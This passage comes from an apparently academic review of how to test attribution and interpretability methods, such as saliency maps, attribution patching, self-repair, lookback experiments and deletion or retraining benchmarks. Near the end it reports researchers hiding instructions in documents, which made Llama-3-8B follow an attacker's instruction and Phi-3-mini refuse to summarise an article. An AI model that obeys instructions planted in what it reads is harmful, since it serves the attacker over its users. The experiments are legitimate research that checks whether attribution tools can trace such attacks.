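They conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture. The maps may still be accurate about the networks. The group trained without the watermark did somewhat worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark affected its output. A network trained with the watermark as a distraction may need to detect it in order to discount it. In both cases, a high score for the watermark could correctly show that the network was sensitive to it, but still mislead readers about what the network had learned to treat as evidence.

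The signs of the attribution scores might distinguish these cases. If a network treats the watermark as evidence of a dog, the watermark's scores should consistently favour "dog", but Clark and colleagues used absolute values, which discard the sign. They had every test picture both with and without the watermark, so they could also check whether the watermark's score matches the change it causes in the network's output.

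A further experiment identified a more basic fault, which is that an arbitrary choice of how pixel values are stored can determine whether the watermark looks important. The researchers stored the same pictures with 0 for white and 1 for black and retrained the networks, which did about as well as before. Gradient SHAP (a fast version of SHAP that uses gradients) and one variant of relevance propagation now gave the watermarked area a lower score when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same for two of the three groups. This would be expected from methods that multiply a slope by the pixel value, because white pixels now had values near zero.

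### Clues nobody suspects

In most of these tests, the experimenter knows where to look. An engineer who has never thought about hospital tags might inspect only X-rays without one. To imitate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of networks that relied on the tag with those of normal networks on untagged images. If the maps look alike, the engineer can't use them to tell that a network relies on the tag.

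For hands, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, which is weak on the paper's own scale. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. The low similarity doesn't establish this, but they may still be right, because the engineer has no normal network for comparison and an unusual map of an untagged X-ray doesn't suggest a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure for the same situation and concludes that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown clues.

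Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been warned about hidden clues gave defective classifiers a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with no explanation. The maps may have raised doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifiers. People who had been warned also gave a median of 3 with the maps. The only group to reject defective classifiers had been warned and used a different tool, which tests a network's response to concepts that the user names.

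These were accidental flaws of the kind that training data can cause. Developers can also deliberately build models whose attribution maps mislead.

Combining many maps may reveal patterns that a person looking at one picture at a time would miss. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages scores for 12 parts of the picture over many images of horses and zebras. In a network trained with 25% watermarked images, the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 out of 12. It changed accuracy by only 3.6%, so an audit based on accuracy alone could easily have missed it. Given Clark and colleagues' results, though, a high rank means little unless it is compared with the rank in a similar network trained without watermarks.

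Networks can also use clues that people can't see, for example to predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) points out that most inspections of maps assume the clue is visible. The paper's tool uses correlations between rankings of image regions to find the regions linked to a sensitive attribute. Nobody has to recognise the clue, but the auditor still has to decide which attribute to investigate.

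Confirming that a network uses the patient's sex is harder than confirming that it relies on a tag, which an experimenter can paste onto other X-rays. If the suspicious region is part of the lung, covering it could also remove signs of disease, so a fall in accuracy would not show whether the network had been using the patient's sex.

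## From highlighted components to a confirmed computation

An experimenter who can't cover one piece of information in the input, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray, may still be able to find where the model stores it. The experimenter then scores parts of the model, such as attention heads or single neurons, instead of words or pixels. Maps of these components have the same faults as maps of inputs. They can miss a component that matters, and a reader can't tell from even an accurate score what the component computes.

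### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, which quickly takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. On a 1,024-token prompt, it has 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron once per token.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects together:

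estimated effect = (n′ − n) · ∂f/∂n

Here n is the component's value on the original prompt, n′ is its value on the other prompt, and the slope of the target score f comes from the original run. The method takes two runs and one backward pass, however many components there are. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this is the same method as gradient times input, with the other prompt as the baseline.

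Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to decide which components to patch first. Patching exposes any component whose estimate was too high. But a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero may never be patched, so false negatives do more harm than false positives.

A saturated softmax can cause false negatives. The softmax is the formula that turns an attention head's scores into weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between "France" and a comma, and the logit of "Paris" is 5 times the weight on "France". Let s be the score of "France" minus the score of the comma, so that the weight on "France" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On the original prompt, s is 6 and the weight is 0.9975. Patching in the value at "France" from another prompt lowers s to −2 and the weight to 0.119.

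| Method | Change in the weight | Change in the logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −0.878 | −4.39 |
| Attribution patching | −0.020 | −0.10 |
| Attribution patching with the weight recomputed | −0.878 | −4.39 |

At s = 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. Multiplying that by the drop of 8 gives an estimate of 0.02, which misses nearly 98% of the effect. Swapping the two prompts gives a slope of 0.105 and an estimated change in the weight of 0.84, close to the true 0.878. Whether the head looks important can therefore depend on which prompt is treated as the original.

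Kramár and colleagues propose the correction in the last row of the table. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra runs for all the heads together. Arora and colleagues describe a more recent method, GIM, which softens the softmax during the backward pass by halving the scores. In this example, that would raise the estimated change in the weight from 0.02 to only 0.18.

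Cancellation also causes false negatives. Suppose a neuron raises the target score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 11%, the two parts almost cancel and the estimate is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, then averages the absolute estimates. In a model with 20 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, and the final average is about 0.54. That is about half the true effect, but enough to move the neuron up the ranking.

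Kramár and colleagues tested both corrections (together called AtP\*) on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country that Barcelona or Beijing is in. Plain attribution patching already found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives, which included patching random groups. For attention heads, most of the further improvement came from recomputing the weights. On single pairs of prompts, GradDrop found a few important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

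The researchers suggest patching random subsets of the components not patched individually, to put a statistical upper limit on any missed effect. This works if the effect of a group is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

### Components that stand in for one another

Effects don't add up like this when later components compensate for a missing one, which is known as self-repair. Unlike the redundant inputs in min(1, x₁ + x₂), which are both present from the start, the substitute in self-repair may contribute nothing until the original component is gone.

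Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". Head B, in a later layer, adds 3 to the same logit, but only when A's output is missing.

| Run | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A removed, B free to react | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A removed, B held at its normal output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A lowers the logit by only 1, although A supplied all 4 points in the normal run. Removing A while holding B at its normal output lowers the logit by the full 4, which is A's direct effect. Kramár and colleagues cite *The hydra effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) for the observation that these two measures often disagree substantially because later components change to compensate.

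In their own measurements of the largest Pythia model, two of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, later layers cancelled 81% and 92% of these direct effects. Such neurons are unusual. Among those with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so the total effect was usually larger.

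A high ratio doesn't prove self-repair either. In the example, B might normally subtract 3 from the logit and stop doing so when A is removed. Removing A would still lower the logit by 1, but that would accurately measure A's net effect. Recording B's output in the normal run would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 0 with self-repair and −3 in this case.

Direct effects can't replace removal tests, because a component that works only by passing information to later components has no direct effect. This is true of every neuron before the last position of the prompt. If a removal test finds little effect, the experimenter should therefore also check whether the later components changed their output.

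### Learning scores from patches of many components

Patching one component at a time can't show which components replace each other, and testing every combination is impractical. Matryoshka attribution, the method that Arora and colleagues introduce, instead learns the scores by patching many components at once. Every component starts with a score of 0, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number k, the budget of components to keep.
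2. Give each component with score s a weight σ(s + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and c makes the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, with each component's output mixed with its output on the other prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the original computation, and a weight of 0 replaces it entirely.
4. Adjust the scores so that the original answer gains on the other prompt's answer.

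With three components that score 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so a larger budget keeps every component that a smaller one keeps. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent are a variant of integrated gradients. Further training can correct scores that don't help preserve the answer.

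They tested the method on a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The benchmark keeps the k highest-ranked components, replaces all the others, and measures D, the lead of the original answer's logit over the other answer's:

faithfulness = (D with k kept − D with none kept) / (D with all kept − D with none kept)

The final score is the area under this curve as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It also did significantly better than patching each component separately, as we would expect if components interact.

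If the kept components behaved like the full model at every size, faithfulness would always be 1 and the area would be about 1, so a score of 5.6 does not show that they behave like it. Suppose the original answer leads by 2 in the full model and trails by 2 when every component is replaced. A faithfulness of 5.6 would then require a lead of more than 20. A ranking can produce such a lead by keeping the components that favour the answer and replacing those that oppose it, even though both kinds were active in the normal run.

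Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that large sets of components dominate it. They add a second measure that counts how often the original answer stays ahead and gives small sets more weight. On that measure, their method beats integrated gradients for some kinds of components and is close behind for others. A version that draws small budgets more often beats integrated gradients.

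The rankings from Matryoshka attribution and the weaker gradient methods differed mainly on whole MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. They hardly differed on attention heads. This fits Kramár and colleagues' suspicion that gradients work less well for large components, where a patch changes more at once.

The method gives each component one score for a whole task, so it can't show that a component mattered for a particular answer. It also doesn't show what a component does. Two attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B rank highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months. This suggests that the tasks share some computation, but the heads might represent numbers, find the operands or pass the result forward.

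### Scores for features with a meaning

Components would be easier to interpret if each one stood for something recognisable. Sparse autoencoders are meant to make this possible by rewriting a model's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* splits the values in the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features. It trains two classifiers to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and uses SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifiers' output.

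They then raised one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded the change in the logit difference, "wonderful" minus "awful". The table shows rank correlations over 116 features.

| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| The linear classifier's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |

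SHAP weakly indicated which features had large effects and did not reliably indicate the direction of those effects. The linear classifier's own weights, which can be read without an attribution method, predicted direction better.

The way the researchers averaged the scores may explain much of this. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP score equals its weight times the difference between its mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. All the sentences come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly due to chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean activation of 0.50 in the test sentences, its score is 0.04 when the background mean is 0.48 and −0.04 when it is 0.52. The sign of the average score therefore gives almost no information about direction. Scores for individual sentences avoid this problem, but even when only active features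 were counted, their correlation with direction was just 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

The SHAP scores also explain a different output from the one the researchers measured. They explain the classifiers' outputs, but GPT-2 doesn't use either classifier to choose between "wonderful" and "awful", so a score could be accurate for a classifier and still fail this test. It would be fairer to attribute GPT-2's own logit difference to the features.

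The study also used pairs of sentences with a known difference. In 100 pairs the researchers added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", and in another 100 they deleted the only sentiment word. GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction for 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an addition but only 52% after a deletion, where guessing gives 50%.

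The researchers' explanation is that a deletion's effects are spread too thinly to detect. A feature that responded to the deleted word may also be inactive in the shortened sentence and so contribute little to the classifier's output. In that case, the low score would be correct for the shortened sentence but would not show what had changed.

### Predicting the answer after a swap

Even an accurate score only measures how much a component matters. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (ICLR 2026), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) went further by proposing a complete computation and predicting the model's answer after each change to it. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, on questions about what characters in a story believe, as in the example of the mislabelled box.

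In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Both containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". According to the hypothesis, it gets there in four steps:

1. It labels the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, so Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
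2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the last position of the prompt. Attention matches these copies with the labels stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
4. In later layers, it uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and retrieve it.

Like pointers in a computer program, the copied labels record where a piece of data is without containing it. In the formula for attention weights, the copy at the last position produces q and the stored label produces k. The product of q and k is large where the copy and the label match. Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback.

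The researchers tested steps 3 and 4 with a second story, printed in full in their slides for *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks*. In it, Carla fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with water. The question is the same, but the answer, "tea", is now the first drink. The researchers copied the internal values at the last position of this story into the run on the original story, one layer at a time.

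If those values contain the word "tea", the answer should change to "tea". If they contain only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink of the original story and answer "beer". That answer would be wrong for the original story, and the second story doesn't mention beer. The hypothesis predicts "beer" in the middle layers, before the model has retrieved the word, and "tea" in the later layers.

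Both predictions held. Copying the values at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently changed the answer to "beer". Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer to the second story's drink in all 80 pairs of stories tested. The paper shows the exact success rates for "beer" only in a graph.

A separate experiment tested the labels stored at the drinks. The researchers retold the original story in reverse order, with Carla first. They took the internal values at "beer" and "coffee" from this version and put them at the same words in the original, so each word received values computed for that word but with the opposite labels. If the model had stored the names "Carla" and "cup" at "coffee", the answer should have stayed "coffee". If it had stored their order, the labels for Carla and the cup in the question should have matched those at "beer". The answer changed to "beer" most reliably in layers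 33 to 38.

The hypothesis also predicts that swapping the order labels at the characters and containers should not change the answer. This swap changes both the labels stored at the drinks and the copies that the question uses, so the two still match at "coffee". In the experiment, the swap did not reliably change the answer. When the researchers held the values at the drinks fixed, only the question's copies changed, and swaps in layers 20 to 34 switched the answer to "beer".

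### Why a map of the words could not show this

A perfect map of the original story would probably highlight "coffee", "Carla" and "cup". It would highlight the same words if the model stored Carla's name at "coffee" or carried the word itself forward from the start. The map can't show "second drink", because that label isn't a word in the prompt.

Changing the words doesn't settle the question either. Under each of these explanations, replacing "coffee" with "juice" should change the answer to "juice", and telling the story in reverse order should leave it at "coffee".

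Scores for components have a similar limit. Suppose attribution patching gives the last position at layer 40 a high score because patching it lowers the logit of "coffee". The logit would fall whether the patch brought in the word "tea" or the label "first drink". Telling these apart requires seeing which answer replaces "coffee", which the score doesn't measure.

### What the swaps leave open

The story has only two drinks, so one would also expect the answer "beer" if a swap merely ruled out "coffee". This explanation is less likely for stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, because ruling out "coffee" would still leave two drinks to choose from. Prakash and colleagues ran the swaps on such stories with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, and report the same computation.

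The stories also follow a fixed template, so the first drink is always at about the same place in the text, and the model could be storing that place instead of the order. Swaps between more varied stories from another dataset support the hypothesis that it stores the order. In one pair, the answer to one story was "thrilling plot", the first of its two options. Copying the model's internal values from that story into one about milk should change the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the first option there. Swaps like this had the predicted effect in nearly the same layers as before. But the model encoded the labels in different parts of its internal values for the two datasets, so a detector for "second drink" built on the restaurant stories might fail on other datasets.

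Most of the experiments replaced every internal value at a position, which may carry over more than the label. So the researchers also searched for a smaller part of the values that was enough to produce the predicted answer. This narrows down where the label is, but because the search selected for that answer, it could have found a part that works only by accident. The researchers reduced this risk by validating on separate examples.

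It is less clear that the swaps reveal anything specific to beliefs. In the restaurant stories, Carla is right about what her cup contains, so a model could answer by looking up which drink goes with which character and container, without representing anyone's mental state. A question about a false belief, like the one about the mislabelled box, requires the model to keep the character's view separate from the facts. The other dataset includes such questions, but Prakash and colleagues call their evidence from it preliminary.

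In some stories, an added sentence states that one character can see the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with another lookback. Swapping the internal values at that sentence affected the answer in layers 10 to 23, while swapping those at the question and the answer position affected it only after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when the researchers swapped both sets. This is consistent with a lookback, because swapping only one set would leave a pointer that no longer matches its target, but the same gap could appear if the model copied the information gradually over several layers. The researchers suspect that the lookback retrieves the label of the character being watched, but say that stories with two characters can't settle this.

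All 80 pairs used stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes, but the same swaps could help explain them. Suppose the model wrongly answers "beer" to the original story. An experimenter could take the label "second drink" from a story that the model answers correctly and insert it at the last position in layer 40. If the answer changed to "coffee", the model had probably retrieved the wrong label in step 3. If it stayed "beer", the fault would more likely be in step 4, where the model should use the label to find the drink.

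## Deleting the highlighted words as a test of the map

Researchers who propose a new attribution method usually test it by deleting the words that the map ranks highest and measuring how far the target score falls. This is easier than swapping a label inside a network, which requires access to the network's internal values and a hypothesis about what they contain.

In an example with invented numbers, a model reads "Anna hid the key upstairs", followed by a question about where the key is, and gives "upstairs" a probability of 0.96. An attribution map ranks the words from highest to lowest: "upstairs", "key", "hid", "Anna", "the". The experimenter deletes the words one after another, leaves the question intact, and records the probability of "upstairs" after each deletion.

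| Words deleted so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the top of the ranking | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| From the bottom | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| In a random order ("hid", "the", "upstairs", "Anna") | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The map passes because the probability falls much faster when words are deleted from the top of the ranking than in random order, and much more slowly when they are deleted from the bottom. A real test would average over many texts and random orders. The average in the first row is a simple deletion score. For an insertion score, the experimenter starts with no words and adds them back from the top of the ranking, which produces the same texts as deletion from the bottom, in reverse.

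Deletion and insertion tests can rate the same map differently when a text repeats its evidence. Suppose a review praises a film in six places. A map does well on insertion if it ranks any one of them first, but it does well on deletion only if it ranks all six near the top, because any praise left in the text still supports the verdict. This may explain some results in Huang and Chan's *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026). They deleted or inserted 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict on a film. On this measure, a good map has a high deletion score and a low insertion score.

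| Method | Deletion, long reviews | Deletion, single sentences | Insertion, long reviews | Insertion, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.172 | 0.258 |
| Gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.136 | 0.222 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.128 | 0.217 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.083 | 0.175 |

The two gradient methods did slightly worse than a random ranking on deletion but clearly better on insertion. Value Zeroing did best of the four throughout, but the deletion test favors it. Value Zeroing scores a token by zeroing the token's internal representation and measuring the change in output, so a deletion test partly repeats the measurement that produced the map.

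### Text with holes

A deletion can also lower the target score because the text no longer makes sense. Deleting "hid" in the example leaves "Anna the key upstairs". If the training data contained few such sentences, the model might assign more probability to a reply such as "What does this mean?", and the probability of "upstairs" could drop to 0.40 although the word is still in the input. The test would then count that drop in favor of a map that ranked "hid" first.

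*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this problem can be for images by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly, but only 0.5% of the damaged ones. A new network trained on damaged photographs got 63.53% of them right. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the first network failed largely because it had never seen such pictures.

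Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test picture with the attribution method, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five new networks from scratch for each setting. If the method is good, removing its top-ranked pixels should make accuracy fall faster than removing random ones. The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Two methods that combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of a picture did far better. One averages the squares of the maps, and the other takes their variance.

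### A retrained model is a different model

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. But a network can ignore informative inputs. In the earlier example of a coin flip and its copy, a model that computes f = x₁ depends entirely on x₁, yet removing x₁ and retraining doesn't lower accuracy, because the new model can use x₂. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

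Hooker and colleagues made data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and ranked the other 12 first. When they deleted inputs in that order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only retraining exposes the bad ranking. But in their formula all the inputs share the same noise, which is typically about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use an uninformative input to subtract that noise from an informative one, just as x₁ − x₂ recovers z when x₁ = z + noise and x₂ = noise. Removing x₂ would then damage the original model's answer, but a retrained model could cancel the noise using the four informative inputs alone. The ranking was wrong about which inputs carried information about the label, but the original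 model may well have used the 12 it put first.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that blurry maps also do better on ROAR. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The shape of the removed area also matters. Networks retrained on photographs of 200 bird species reached 71% accuracy with a random half of the pixels removed, but only 28% with one random rectangle of the same area removed. Neither choice of pixels depends on the network, so part of a method's success on ROAR may come from highlighting compact patches.

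Retraining a large language model for every attribution method and every share of deleted words would also take far too much computation, so researchers looked for ways to change a text while keeping it natural.

### Rewriting the highlighted words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced the highlighted words with fluent text to change the model's answer. They trained separate language models as editors to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. If the model under test classifies a review as positive, the procedure masks the 10% of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest, and an editor fills the gaps to make the review negative. If the classification doesn't change, the procedure masks 20%, and so on up to 50%. An attribution method counts as more faithful if fewer tokens have to be masked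 to change the classification.

They first checked which kinds of change produce unusual text. They counted a text as unusual if the model under test gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the last row, three editors.

| Change to the highlighted tokens | Unusual to a general instruction-tuned Gemma-2b | Unusual to Gemma-2b fine-tuned for the task |
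|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0–2% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–1% |
| Hidden from attention | 63–81% | 0% |
| Rewritten by an editor | 1–11% | 0–2% |

Fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to odd language, so this measure of unusual text works poorly for fine-tuned models. The low figures in the last column therefore don't show that the masked sentences are normal. For the general model, rankings of the attribution methods agreed well between editors but poorly between the other kinds of change.

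On single-sentence reviews, the editors had to change an average of 32% to 36% of the tokens to reverse the fine-tuned model's prediction when they followed the gradient norm, and 44% to 46% when they followed a random ranking. Sentences for which the prediction never changed count as 50%. Integrated gradients did no better than random, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh computed it with only five steps along the path, which may be too few. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random ranking for the general model.

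Replacing the highlighted words with fluent text can also mislead, because the new words can change the meaning of the sentence. In "The soup was truly wonderful", changing "truly" to "hardly" would reverse the model's answer even if the model had originally relied only on "wonderful". The test shows that new words in those places can change the answer, but not that the model used the original ones.

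### Keeping the same number of words

Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score and blank out the rest. One measure rewards a map if the kept words preserve the model's output. Another removes words with those same probabilities and rewards the map if the output changes. Huang and Chan found that this approach favours maps with high scores overall. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient methods kept only 18 to 21. On the first measure, the random scores got 0.132 and the gradient methods got 0.086 to 0.089.

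Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a map's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. With scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, the test keeps an average of one word out of four. With their square roots, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it keeps an average of 1.8 words, and the ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and average the results.

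With this correction, every method preserved the output better on average than random scores did. The methods got 0.459–0.505 on Llama, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and 0.419–0.467 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.365. The removal measure separated the methods from random scores less well. On Mistral-7B, random scores got 0.499 and the methods got 0.490–0.520.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on the removal measure for both models. On Llama, it drops from first to fourth without one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where results ranged from 1.6 to 2.4. A value above 1 means the damaged text changed the output more than blanking out all the text did, which looks more like an effect of broken input than of missing evidence. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines by trying five settings and keeping the best for each dataset and model.

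Attribution methods outperformed random scores only when the target share was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs the surrounding words or whether the maps put the top words in the wrong order. Blanking out most of a text's words may also damage it too much for the choice of words to matter.

### What each kind of change can establish

The sentence about Anna shows how the main alternatives differ when the experimenter tests the word "upstairs".

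| Change | New sentence | What a changed answer can establish | Another possible reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Anna hid the key | The answer depends on the word being there | The text is broken or has a new meaning |
| Masking | Anna hid the key ___ | The same, with every other word in its old position | The model doesn't know how to read the mask |
| Neutral replacement | Anna hid the key somewhere | The answer depends on this particular word | The new word implies that the place is unknown |
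| Competing fact | Anna hid the key outside | The word determines the answer, if it becomes "outside" | The model repeats any place it finds |

As with "France" and "Italy", only the swap predicts a specific new answer. We can easily test its remaining weakness by adding "Tom hid the map downstairs" and checking whether the answer still follows Anna's sentence. Swaps take more work than deletions because someone has to write a competing fact that fits, while a program can delete words from any text.

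If the answer stays the same after a removal, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use the removed words. The text may state the fact twice, the model may have learned it in training, or later components may compensate for the missing words. Swapping in a different fact handles stored knowledge better, because the new fact contradicts what the model learned. If the prompt states the fact twice, the experimenter has to change both statements.

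### Learning scores from many removals

Some methods use removals to build the map itself. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the sentences of a source text by how much they contributed to a model's response:

1. Make random versions of the text, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half.
2. For each version, measure the probability p that the model would give the original response, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
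3. Fit the formula b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ to these values, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.
4. Use the weights wᵢ as the scores.

For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough to score 98 sentences. This works because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. Two mattered here, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

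To check the scores, the researchers remove new random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and compare the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the actual probabilities. The correlation between the two rankings is called the linear datamodeling score. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* reports 0.77 to 0.97 for ContextCite across three models and three datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got lower values when they scored single words, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do. But sentences can also depend on each other. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

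They expect the formula to fail when many sentences contain the same fact. If five sentences each state where the key is, a random removal deletes all five only once in 32 times on average. With 32 removals, there is about a 36% chance that none deletes all five, and the fact would then seem not to matter.

AT2, one of the methods in the password test, learns once how much weight to give each attention head, so it needs no new removals for each text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new text then takes less than half as long as one run, and the scores predict the effects of removals about as well as a formula fitted to that text with many removals.

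The researchers removed tokens during training by hiding them from the model's attention, so AT2 may have learned to predict some of the disruption that Liu found with hidden filler. This could be one reason it gave so much of its score to filler in the password test. Attention also reflects every word to which the model assigns a high probability. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, even though the map is supposed to explain only "cat".

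### Why agreement with removals isn't independent confirmation

A high linear datamodeling score shows that a method predicts the effects of removals it hasn't seen. But if removing a sentence breaks the text, the new removals break it in the same way as the old ones, and a method can score well by predicting that damage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* makes the related point that tests based on removals favour methods that share their assumptions. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score in all nine comparisons of four methods.

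The measure can also miss how inputs combine. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), which applies the measure to training examples, notes that different functions can have the same scores and therefore the same predicted sums. For example, Shapley values give each input ½ in both the capped sum min(1, x₁ + x₂) and the product x₁x₂. The predicted sums are then 0, ½, ½ and 1 for no inputs, each input alone, and both together. The actual outputs are 0, 1, 1, 1 for the capped sum and 0, 0, 0, 1 for the product. The rank correlation is 0.82 in both cases, although the capped sum needs only one input to reach 1 and the product needs both.

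*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* proposes measuring whether answers are correct. This gives a more practical result but still requires removing text. On cybersecurity questions with six reference passages each, keeping only ContextCite's top passage gave Qwen3-32B 57% of the benefit of the full text. Removing that passage reduced the benefit by only 7%, presumably because the others contained much of the same information.

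Planting an instruction in a document makes it possible to check a map without treating the effects of removing text as the right answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text in documents to make Llama-3-8B follow an attacker's instruction, which worked in 91 of 100 cases. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 90 of those 91. These cases are easy because a single passage determines the response and nothing else in the document supports it.

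In one of their tests on another model, Phi-3-mini, they hid text in an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite attributed the refusal mainly to a different sentence, about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused without the hidden text, so ContextCite was right to attribute the refusal mainly to something else. Replacing the sentence about the protester with a harmless fact about him would show whether the original sentence caused the refusal.
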